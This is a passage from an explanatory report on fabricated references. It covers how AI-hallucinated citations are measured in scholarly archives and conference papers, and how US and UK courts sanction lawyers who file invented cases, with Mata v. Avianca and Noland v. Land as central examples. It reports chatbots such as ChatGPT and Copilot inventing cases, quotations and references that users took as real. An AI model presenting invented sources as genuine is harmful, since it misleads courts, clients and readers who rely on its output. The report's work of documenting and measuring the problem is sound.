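| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | Medicine and biology | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 (whole archive) |

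The software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large research catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This step matched 95.1% of the references. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, then removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. Correcting badly extracted titles reduced this to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

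Some real references fail all these steps, because of a formatting fault, for example, or because the work is not in any major index. Zhao and colleagues used the period before language models came into wide use to measure how often this happens. In all four archives the unmatched share stayed fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then rose. They attribute the increase to hallucination:

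estimated hallucinated share = current unmatched share − unmatched share before language models

By this method, the four archives gained about 12,700 hallucinated references in August 2025. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the total for 2025 is 146,932.

The calculation can't show that any particular reference is false. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 references had no match before 2022, and that 14 have none now. The excess is 4, but the calculation can't show which 4 of the 14 a model invented. When Zhao and colleagues compare authors, they give every unmatched reference from the same period the same probability of being a hallucination. In this example, that probability would be 4/14, or about 29%, so an accusation against an author on that evidence alone would probably be wrong.

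The method also assumes that ordinary errors would have stayed at their old level. If authors had started citing more material that the catalogues don't cover, the unmatched share would have risen without any hallucination. There is some evidence that language models are a major cause. On arXiv, the estimated rate is higher in subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing, and the same pattern holds for individual papers. The correlation across subfields is 0.44, so other causes may also contribute.

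Zhao and colleagues regard their total as a lower bound because they looked only for false titles. Their use of Google Scholar may lower the total further, since an invented title that several papers have copied can pass as real. They found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that appear in reference lists but match no publication they could locate.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search tools and research assistants, which compile references automatically, may explain the delay. Maxim Topaz, interviewed in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), points instead to the 100 to 200 days that biomedical papers usually take from submission to publication. That may account for part of the delay in journals, but not on arXiv, where papers usually appear within days.

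### Who cites false references, and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues found that the false references are spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points over the study period, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. Heavily affected papers were more common on SSRN, where the two shares grew by 7.4 and 2.0 points. The researchers conclude that the problem is not limited to a few offenders. Their figures indicate that many papers are affected, but not necessarily many authors, because one careless author can write many papers with one or two false references in each.

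Less experienced authors were more likely to cite works that do not exist. Zhao and colleagues compared the last authors of papers that had unmatched references with those of other papers from the same field and time. By 2022, last authors who cited hallucinated works had published about 62% fewer papers on arXiv and bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 they were publishing about as much as the comparison group. Hallucinated citations were also more common among people writing alone or in small teams, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list.

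On arXiv, names in false references were 22.2% less likely than names in real ones to belong to anyone with a publication record. When they did match a real researcher, that person had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. Male names were also somewhat more common, although Zhao and colleagues call that evidence only suggestive. This pattern would be expected if models build references from the names that occur most often in their training text. The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors, so models may be shifting credit towards them through accurate citations as well.

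### What moderation and peer review let through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not systematically check their references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 papers that the moderators had rejected and estimated that 2.2% of the references were hallucinated by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, 78.8% of the nonexistent references passed moderation, because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects.

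Journals removed few of the hallucinated references. The researchers compared the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints in PubMed Central with the original preprints, all of which had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Rates were lower in the most influential tenth of journals and higher in the least influential tenth, with no clear trend in between.

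Reviewers seldom look for fabricated citations. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, of whom 30 answered questions about reviewing. Of those reviewers, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% said they had never suspected a fake one. Among all respondents, 41.5% admitted to copying BibTeX entries without checking them. The sample is small, and actual habits may be worse because people tend to exaggerate their own diligence.

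### Counts from medicine and computer science

Topaz led an audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, that tried to identify individual fabrications among about 125 million references in 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers. Fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. Review articles, which doctors use when they write treatment guidelines, had 16.7 per 10,000, compared with 10.6 for other papers. In one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. Topaz told 林 that the audit did not establish the cause, and that weak journal checks and businesses selling ready-made papers had probably contributed.

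These figures are far lower than those of Zhao and colleagues, though both show a steep rise. The PubMed Central papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so a hallucinated share of 0.27% implies almost 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers, over twenty times the *Lancet* figure. One likely reason is that the *Lancet* team had to find grounds for calling each reference fabricated, while Zhao and colleagues counted any excess over the old level. The *Lancet* figure is therefore better evidence of a minimum, and the larger one depends more on its assumptions.

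Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers published at eight leading AI and security conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found at least one invalid reference in 1.07% of them. The annual share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025. Not all of these errors came from language models. The most common one, a wrong title for the well-known AugMix paper, appeared in 16 papers, and the researchers traced it to a probable fault in a conference website's "cite" button.

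GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. GPTZero's staff then checked the references that the software flagged. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the 100 fabricated references they found, which appeared in 53 papers, or about 1% of those accepted. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, each fabricated reference was wrong in more than one detail, so a reader could have noticed a problem without checking every detail.

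Other conferences show sharper increases. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found false references in 20 papers (0.28%) at the main language processing conferences in 2024 and in 275 papers (2.59%) in 2025. The share at one of these conferences, EMNLP 2025, was 3.7%. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Hua and colleagues (2026) confirmed 3 hallucinated references at a leading computing education symposium in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one.

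### How conferences and journals have responded

Conferences have begun to check references before publication. The organisers of ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, warned authors about fabricated citations. The ACL 2026 conference on language processing checked the final versions of accepted papers and found that more than 100 cited nonexistent works, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). In Xu and colleagues' survey, 70.2% of researchers strongly supported automatic checks when authors submit a paper, although 91.5% thought authors were primarily responsible for accuracy.

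At *The Lancet*, software flags references it can't confirm in any database, and editors investigate further. In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026), deputy editor Sabine Kleinert said the journal rejects papers with inappropriate hallucinated references, even if it had initially accepted them, and may contact the authors' institution. She added that current tools can't reliably catch the most realistic fabricated references.

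Some journals have retracted papers over fabricated citations. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary that the journal *PNAS* withdrew in July 2026, nine months after publishing it. Its authors had used Microsoft Copilot only to turn PubMed identification numbers into formatted references, and had not checked the results. Most of the dozen or so references do not appear in public databases. Topaz had a similar experience when a chatbot asked to polish a commentary added a false reference. Topaz missed it when checking the references, but the journal's editor caught it.

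Retractions are still rare. When Topaz's team did the *Lancet* audit, 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references had been neither corrected nor retracted. The people named in such references may never find out. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to scholars, including Sarah Richardson, about false citations to their work.

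## The duty to check what is filed in court

A journal that finds invented references can reject or retract the paper. A court can also penalise the person who filed them, because anyone who signs a court document vouches for the law it cites. In US federal courts, this duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which long predates language models and applies whatever tool the signer used.

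### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11, a person who signs or files a document certifies that its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing it. They certify this only to the best of their knowledge and belief, which they must have formed "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". People who represent themselves make the same certification as lawyers.

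In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the federal judge P. Kevin Castel explains that a lawyer doesn't break the rule merely by misstating the law or making an argument with little chance of success. But an invented decision is not existing law, so citing one gives an argument no support. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps relying on a document after learning that its citations are false breaks the rule again.

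How much fault a court must find before it sanctions a lawyer depends on who raised the matter. If the opposing side asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. After that, the court need only find that the filing was objectively unreasonable. If the court acts on its own, the lawyer gets no such period, and the federal appeals court that covers New York requires bad faith. Bad faith includes "conscious avoidance", which means knowing that something is very probably false and choosing not to check, but it does not include carelessness. A law firm normally shares liability for a violation by one of its lawyers.

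Lawyers also owe duties of candour, competence and supervision under rules of professional conduct, which each state enforces through its own disciplinary system. New York's candour rule forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court, or to leave an earlier one uncorrected. A lawyer who cites an invented case, honestly believing it is real, has not broken the first part of the rule, but must correct the statement on learning the truth. The duty of competence extends to tools, and the notes to California's rule mention "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". The duty of supervision makes senior lawyers responsible for how their firm's staff work.

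The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest association of lawyers in the United States, applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion is advisory because the states write the binding rules. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the opinion requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on how staff may use AI. It also says that the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". That flexibility is sensible for a first summary of a client's own papers, but later decisions have left much less of it for citations in court filings.

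### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had sued after the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was a "super search engine".

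Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit, and it replied in general terms without citing cases. He then typed requests that took the existence of such cases for granted, including "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT produced them.

One of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number and a panel of three real appeal judges, one of whom sat on a different court. The opinion first described a claim over the death of George Varghese, then a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". It cited other nonexistent cases, as well as real ones that were irrelevant to the point.

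Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document on 1 March 2023 under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases.

On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, but neither LoDuca nor Schwartz withdrew the document. In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got more time by telling the court that he was on holiday, when Schwartz was the one going away. On 25 April, LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with excerpts from the invented decisions attached. The affidavit did not mention that Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it. The first admission came on 25 May, almost three months after the filing, once Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions.

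Castel wrote that if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March or April, the record "would look quite different". He found that Schwartz acted in bad faith because of his later conduct, including his silence about the failed search and his misleading claim that ChatGPT had only supplemented his research. Castel noted that poor research alone would have been unreasonable but not bad faith. The court also punished conduct that came before the cover-up. LoDuca's bad faith began on 1 March, when he signed the filing without making any inquiry, although he knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law.

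Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them, and to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. The amount was low because a Rule 11 sanction may not exceed what deterrence requires, and Castel thought that the publicity and the lawyers' embarrassment had already provided much of that deterrence.

*Mata* was not quite the first case of its kind. Charlotin's online database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists a May 2023 appeal in Western Australia in which a man representing himself cited authorities that did not exist. The court suspected that he had used ChatGPT but did not establish that he had.

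### Ignorance as a defence

Schwartz had some excuse for not knowing that a chatbot could invent a case, since ChatGPT was three months old when he used it. By 2025 that excuse was much weaker. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), a leasing agent went to the California Court of Appeal after losing a claim for unpaid wages and commission. Of the 23 case quotations in her lawyer's opening brief, 21 were fabricated. Most of the cases were real and would have turned up in a search by name, but they did not contain the quoted words.

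The lawyer had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and told the court that he had not known they could fabricate authorities. The judges believed him but still sanctioned him. They held that a filing should contain no citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified", whether it came from AI or anywhere else. A lawyer must check AI output as carefully as a law clerk's work. The judges also pointed out that newspapers had covered the problem for years and that the State Bar of California had published guidance in November 2023. When the lawyer then argued that other, real cases supported his points, the court answered that finding them was his job.

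Good faith counted for less in *Noland* partly because the legal test was different. Castel was acting on his own initiative under Rule 11, so he had to find bad faith. The California judges used their power to sanction frivolous appeals and breaches of the rules on briefs, without finding any intent to deceive.

The California court ordered the lawyer to pay $10,000, which it called conservative in view of his remorse. That is twice what the two lawyers and their firm paid together in *Mata*, although Judge Castel had found bad faith there. Castel chose the smallest sum he thought would deter, whereas the California court started from what it costs to process a frivolous appeal. The size of a fine is therefore a poor guide to how badly a lawyer behaved, at least when comparing fines from different courts.

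The opposing lawyers in *Noland* asked for their fees but received none. They had not noticed the fabrications until the court raised them, and they had submitted no evidence of their costs. WisBlawg (2025), a University of Wisconsin blog, calls this an unexpected twist and suggests that missing an opponent's fake citations may now put a fee award at risk. The opinion gives lawyers a financial reason to check their opponents' citations, though it doesn't impose a duty to catch fake ones. Two months later, a different district of the California Court of Appeal (2025) applied *Noland* to another lawyer, who had filed a petition with invented citations in May 2024.

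England's High Court reached a similar position in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), which dealt with two matters together. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his own client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that such conduct could amount to contempt of court. *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, September 2026) reported that a tribunal had also banned a lawyer who repeatedly failed to verify AI-assisted submissions.

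### What lawyers do after the error comes to light

Several courts have told lawyers that candour would have reduced the penalty, and Vaquill has collected some of these orders. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have fined her less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), another appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. They had filed a motion to correct their errors without disclosing the use of AI or apologising. In 2023, a Colorado lawyer discovered before a hearing that his citations were false, said nothing to the court, and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it.

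These remarks show what judges say they value, but not how much it helps to confess quickly, because the cases also differ in how many citations were false and how much trouble those citations caused.

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* was a family dispute over a winery in the federal court in Oregon. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs over five months that contained 15 invented cases and eight fabricated quotations. They later deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that had rested on them. Vaquill reports that the judge called this a cover-up and not a correction. The ABA Journal quotes him as describing the case as "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume".

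The lawyers had to pay $110,204.38, the largest sum Vaquill found in any American entry in Charlotin's database that involved a lawyer. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* divides it into a fine of $15,500 and $94,704.38 towards the other side's legal fees, under orders of December 2025 and March 2026. The fine matches the amounts the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) had set in a separate case, $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation, applied to 15 citations and eight quotations. Fixed amounts make fines predictable but don't reflect how the lawyer behaved afterwards, whereas the other penalties in *Couvrette* did.

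The Supreme Court of Ohio went further on 24 November 2026, when it suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that when a federal judge asked her for copies of four cases that nobody could find, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing, she offered three other cases with similar names, from different years or courts. She did not acknowledge that she could not find the four cases until the judge questioned her. The judge ordered her to pay $7,500, and by March 2026 she had paid none of it.

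That suspension is weak evidence of the penalty for false citations alone. The disciplinary complaint covered five client matters, and the lawyer owed more than $647,000 in judgments, mostly to a couple who had won a malpractice case against her over a roofing dispute.

Some lawyers admit the facts without admitting fault. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeal court fined a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations and referred him to the state bar.

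### What happens to the client

Clients usually play no part in the research but may lose the case because of it. The judges in *Noland* thought they could have struck out the brief or dismissed the appeal. They decided the appeal on its merits instead, because nothing suggested that the client knew about the fabrications and the other side had already answered her arguments. She still lost the appeal. In the Ohio lawyer's case, the federal judge declined to hold the client in contempt.

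Courts in Oregon have been stricter. In *Couvrette* the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claims with prejudice, so they cannot bring them again, and NWSidebar reports that he sanctioned the client as well as the lawyers. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the appellant's side asked to replace a brief that attributed fabricated quotations to real cases. The Oregon Court of Appeals refused because the opponent had already spent effort answering the first brief and would have had to answer a substantially new one. It struck out the original and demanded reasons why the appeal should continue. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court dealt with fabricated AI citations for the first time in June 2026 and dismissed the petition.

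The refusal in *Williams* is easier to defend than it first appears, because if a lawyer could always swap a fabricated brief for a sound one, the opponent would bear the cost of the fabrication. But ending the case puts the whole loss on the client, who probably trusted the lawyer. A fee award would compensate the opponent without doing that. A client who loses a good case this way may be able to recover compensation from the lawyer.

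### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on hallucinations in court. He normally includes a decision only if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged, and calls this a judgment call.

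The total has grown quickly. The earliest figures below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the latest from Robert's profile of Charlotin, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

| Date | Cases in the database | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | eDiscovery Today |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | eDiscovery Today |
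| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

Of the 2,184 cases in October, 1,492 were American, partly because American court records are easier to get. Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that point. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction. The median amount in orders involving money was $3,000.

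In Britain, too, most entries concern people without lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 64 of the first 100 British entries as involving people without lawyers and 18 as involving lawyers or law firms. The rest are mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI or behaved dishonestly.

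The best description of the lawyers is in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn. Pfefferkorn took the American entries from Charlotin's database in October 2025, set aside 160 in which people represented themselves, and read the orders in the 114 that involved lawyers. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone, 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, and two were firms of more than 1,000. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and from the defendant's in 31%. Only 34 orders named the tool, and 18 of those named some version of ChatGPT. Others named research products sold to lawyers, six from Westlaw and three from Lexis.

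Pfefferkorn's sample has no figures for how many filings small firms make or how many lawyers use each product, so it cannot show that small firms are more careless or that ChatGPT is the riskiest tool. A large firm may also have staff who catch a false citation before filing, in which case the court never sees it.

The same gap affects the whole database. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the counts can't be turned into a rate, and the database omits false citations that no judge or opponent noticed. The growth since 2025 may also reflect closer scrutiny. eDiscovery Today doubts this because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument is weaker than it looks because the database records decisions, and a false citation that nobody spotted in 2023 didn't lead to one that year.

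Robert's quarterly case counts for 2026 fall from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and plays down the problem because the total is still fairly small. Lee disagrees. In early 2025, Lee expected better technology to deal with the problem soon, but still found it significant 20 months later.

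Charlotin's explanation fits the tests in which the newest models rarely invented references, but part of the fall may come from delays in finding decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026 if Charlotin sorts them by date of decision. The database held 690 cases on 16 December 2025, so he must have added many of the older ones afterwards, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. A fall in invented cases would also be weak evidence about misgrounding.

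### Disclosure and certification rules

Some courts have responded with rules aimed at AI. Disclosure rules require people to state whether they used it, while certification rules require them to state that they have checked the result. Florida's 2026 amendment to its court rules is a certification rule. It requires filers to verify that the legal authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited", as quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

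The main objection to certification rules is that lawyers already have this duty. Castel wrote that "existing rules impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys", and the court in *Noland* reached its result without any rule on AI. The federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher* considered a certification rule for its whole circuit and declined to adopt one. The objection is legally sound, since a lawyer who files an invented case can face sanctions with or without a certificate.

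Supporters are more concerned with how lawyers behave. Dozens of new cases were added to Charlotin's database after the ABA published Opinion 512, and Pfefferkorn suspects that many lawyers never read such warnings. She suggests that lawyers may not take the warnings in until every court makes them declare that they understand the tools can make mistakes, and every state bar requires training on the tools. Even then, she expects some lawyers to sign the declaration and still file false citations.

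*Mata* supports her doubt. LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that his document was true and correct without having opened any of the cases it cited. Almost two months later, he swore to an affidavit that he had no basis for believing. If the risk of perjury did not make him check, an added certification might not have either. A specific certificate could still help a court afterwards, because a lawyer who has certified that the cases exist can hardly claim to have thought checking was someone else's job.

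Disclosure rules are harder to justify. Research services and word processors now have AI built in, so lawyers asked whether they used AI would often have to say yes, and a judge would learn little from the answer. A no could even be misleading if a colleague or client had supplied the research, as happened in *Ayinde*. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers did not identify the tool or only implied that one was used, yet the courts could still establish that the citations were false. Florida's wording avoids the problem because it covers the citations rather than the tool.

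A court can also limit certification to past offenders. In *Lnu*, the appeals court required the sanctioned firm to certify its filings for two years. This approach spares careful lawyers the paperwork but does not prevent first offences.

The strongest argument for a general rule like Florida's concerns people without lawyers, who account for most of the American entries. Rule 11 binds them too, but many will never have heard of it, and they don't receive bar guidance or compulsory training. A sentence on the filing about whether each case exists may be the first warning they get. They can confirm that a case exists with a free search, but many may not know enough law to judge whether it supports their argument.

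## When a hallucination becomes malpractice

A sanction protects the court, and any money usually goes to the court or the opponent. A client harmed by the same filing has to sue the lawyer for malpractice, or professional negligence. The client must prove four things: the lawyer owed a duty, breached it, the breach caused a loss, and the loss can be measured in money.

Justice McCool (2026), in *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart*, describes a case in which the opposing party received compensation but the lawyer's own clients did not. Two grandchildren sued their uncle over changes to family trusts that favoured him. The trial judge ruled that they had sued too late, and they appealed to the Alabama Supreme Court. The uncle's lawyers pointed out that the grandchildren's opening brief contained invented cases and quotations. In his reply brief, the grandchildren's lawyer apologised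 for misquoting two articles, promised that the mistake would not recur, and cited two more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

The court dismissed the appeal and refused to accept new briefs. It ordered the lawyer to pay the uncle $17,200, the estimated cost of responding to the false authorities. The grandchildren received nothing. Justice Mendheim wrote that they would apparently "have been better served by representing themselves".

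### Duty and breach

Duty is seldom in dispute, because lawyers owe their clients reasonable care. They don't normally owe the same duty to the other side, so the uncle in *Ibach* had to rely on sanctions.

Breach is also fairly easy to prove when a lawyer has cited a case that does not exist. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent lawyer would have done, and a competent lawyer opens a case before citing it. Bloomberg Law's *Court Cites Lack of Competent Representation in AI Misuse Case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court reprimanded a Pennsylvania lawyer who "neither read nor verified the existence of the cited authorities" and found that he had broken the state's ethics rule on competence. Breaking an ethics rule isn't automatically malpractice, but many states let a client use the rule as evidence of the standard of care.

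Discipline does not depend on whether the client lost anything. In a Florida appeal that Marshall Dennehey's *Legal Updates for Lawyers' Professional Liability* (2026) describes, a lawyer cited a nonexistent case and attributed text from other decisions to two real ones. She told the court that real Florida law supported the substance of her arguments, but the judges still referred her to the state bar. In a malpractice suit, her explanation could have helped the client, because it implies that an honest brief could have made the same points.

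The client may share the blame. Jezebel's *You Might Want to Check That Your Lawyer Isn't Submitting AI Slop* reports that the judge in *Couvrette*, the Oregon winery dispute, saw "persuasive" evidence that the client had written the briefs with the invented cases. The lawyer would still have had a duty to check them. But most states reduce a client's damages when the client was also careless, and a client who supplied the false authorities would struggle to hold the lawyer liable for all of the loss.

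### The case within a case

Causation is the hardest element to prove. Most American courts ask whether the client would probably have done better if the lawyer had been competent. The client has to show this through what lawyers call a "case within a case", arguing the original dispute again inside the malpractice suit, this time with real authorities.

Suppose a client sues a year after the legal deadline and no exception applies. Her lawyer cites three invented cases that extend the deadline, and the court rejects the claim. The lawyer was negligent, but an accurate brief would have lost too, so the client can't recover the value of the claim. She may recover what she paid for the brief and any sanction the court imposed on her because of it.

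The client in *Noland*, who lost her appeal on its merits, would face this difficulty. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* discusses a similar case, *LeTennier*. A homeowner had defaulted on a mortgage, lost the foreclosure case and then filed several motions to undo the result. The appeals court upheld every order he challenged.

Suppose another client sued in time, but the trial judge miscounted the days and dismissed her $300,000 claim. A binding decision shows the mistake. Her lawyer overlooks that decision and cites invented cases, and the appeal court dismisses the appeal because of them. The dismissal order directly connects the lawyer's conduct to the loss of the appeal. She must still prove that a competent appeal would have succeeded, which is usually a question of law for the judge. A successful appeal would only have sent her claim back for trial, so she must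 also show that she would have won there and that the defendant could have paid.

Courts sometimes end a case because of a lawyer's false citations. Moreno (2026), in *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes*, reports that a New York federal judge imposed case-ending sanctions on the defendant in a trademark suit after his lawyer repeatedly filed false citations. To win a malpractice claim, that client would have to show that his defence was good.

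*Ibach* falls between the two examples. The majority never decided whether the grandchildren had sued too late. Justice Sellers would have decided the question, and he agreed with the trial judge that they had. If they were right, the grandchildren lost nothing through the dismissal. But Sellers was only one of nine justices, and he formed his view after reading briefs that cited very little genuine law supporting the grandchildren.

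A competent lawyer would have had some real law to use. Two of the false quotations resembled real passages in the cited decisions, which hold that a jury should generally decide when a person ought to have discovered a fraud. But a third decision the lawyer cited went against the person suing because the deadline had passed as a matter of law. A malpractice court would have to weigh these authorities and decide an appeal that the Alabama Supreme Court declined to hear.

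The probability of success matters a great deal under this test. If the client with the $300,000 claim had a 60% chance of winning and collecting, she has met the "more likely than not" standard and can recover the full amount. If her chance was 40%, she recovers nothing. English courts can instead award the value of a lost chance, as long as the chance was a real one:

damages = probability of success × value of the claim

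She would then receive $180,000 in the first case and $120,000 in the second. The English approach suits lost appeals better, because the outcome of an unheard appeal is often uncertain.

### Few visible lawsuits

Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, reports that seven of 13 insurers of lawyers saw AI-related claims rise over the past year. Eileen Garczynski of EPIC, the broker that ran the survey, said insurers had worried about AI in earlier years but weren't seeing claims. The survey counts insurers, so those seven could have seen a few disputes or many.

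Few of these disputes are public, and no malpractice judgment over a lawyer's invented citations has become widely known. Causation is probably much of the reason, because a client with a weak case can recover little more than the fees, which may not justify a second lawsuit. Insurers also settle many claims privately, and a malpractice suit often has to wait until the original case ends, whereas a court can impose a sanction within weeks. Most of the American entries in Charlotin's database involve people who represented themselves and so have no lawyer to sue.

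In one malpractice suit involving AI, the plaintiff was the party sanctioned for misusing it. Reaves, a Memphis law firm, sued the larger firm Baker Donelson for malpractice over an employment case that had ended in a judgment of more than $3.6 million against Reaves. According to Bloomberg Law's *Memphis Law Firm Sanctioned Over Repeated Misuse of GenAI Tools* (2026), the judge then ordered Reaves to pay Baker Donelson because Reaves's own filings contained invented quotations.

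### Could competence require using AI?

So far, courts have faulted lawyers for using AI without checking its output. But in a footnote to *Ibach*, Justice Cook wrote that at some point failing to use AI, with appropriate safeguards, "may reflect a lack of competence." He added that lawyers would still have to verify every case they cite.

The standard of care changes as tools improve. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court held these owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Lawyers are adopting AI quickly. Snape cites an industry report in which 69% of legal professionals used generative AI for work in 2026, up from 31% a year earlier.

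Widespread use alone doesn't show that a lawyer who avoids AI is negligent. Many of that 69% may only use it to draft emails. A client would have to identify a task that AI does so much better that no competent lawyer would do it by hand, such as searching a million documents for a contract term. The client would also have to prove that AI would have found something and that the finding would have changed the result. A duty to use AI therefore seems more likely to emerge first for narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. Software that flags nonexistent citations is a good candidate, because a lawyer can confirm each warning by looking up the case.

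### What the insurance covers

A client with a good claim may depend on the lawyer's professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) cover, to get paid. Most policies pay for claims that arise from a "wrongful act" in providing legal services. This typically includes any negligent act, error or omission, according to *AI Hallucinations and Legal Malpractice*, a law firm's analysis. Failing to check citations would ordinarily qualify because it is much like other careless research. The insurer's duty to pay for the lawyer's defence depends on what the client alleges, even if it is still unproven.

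Sean Burke, an insurance broker interviewed in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, is less confident. He thinks an insurer might argue that filing six fictitious cases without adequate checking falls outside "the construct of a legal service". This argument looks weak. Writing a brief for a client is a legal service even if the lawyer does it very badly, and lawyers buy this insurance to cover bad work. Courts also tend to interpret unclear policy wording against the insurer that wrote it.

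Exclusions are a more serious obstacle. Most policies exclude dishonest or fraudulent acts, and some also exclude sanctions, fines and the return of fees. Under a policy with all these exclusions, the lawyer in *Ibach* would probably have to pay the $17,200 himself, but the insurer might still have to cover a claim by the grandchildren for the lost appeal.

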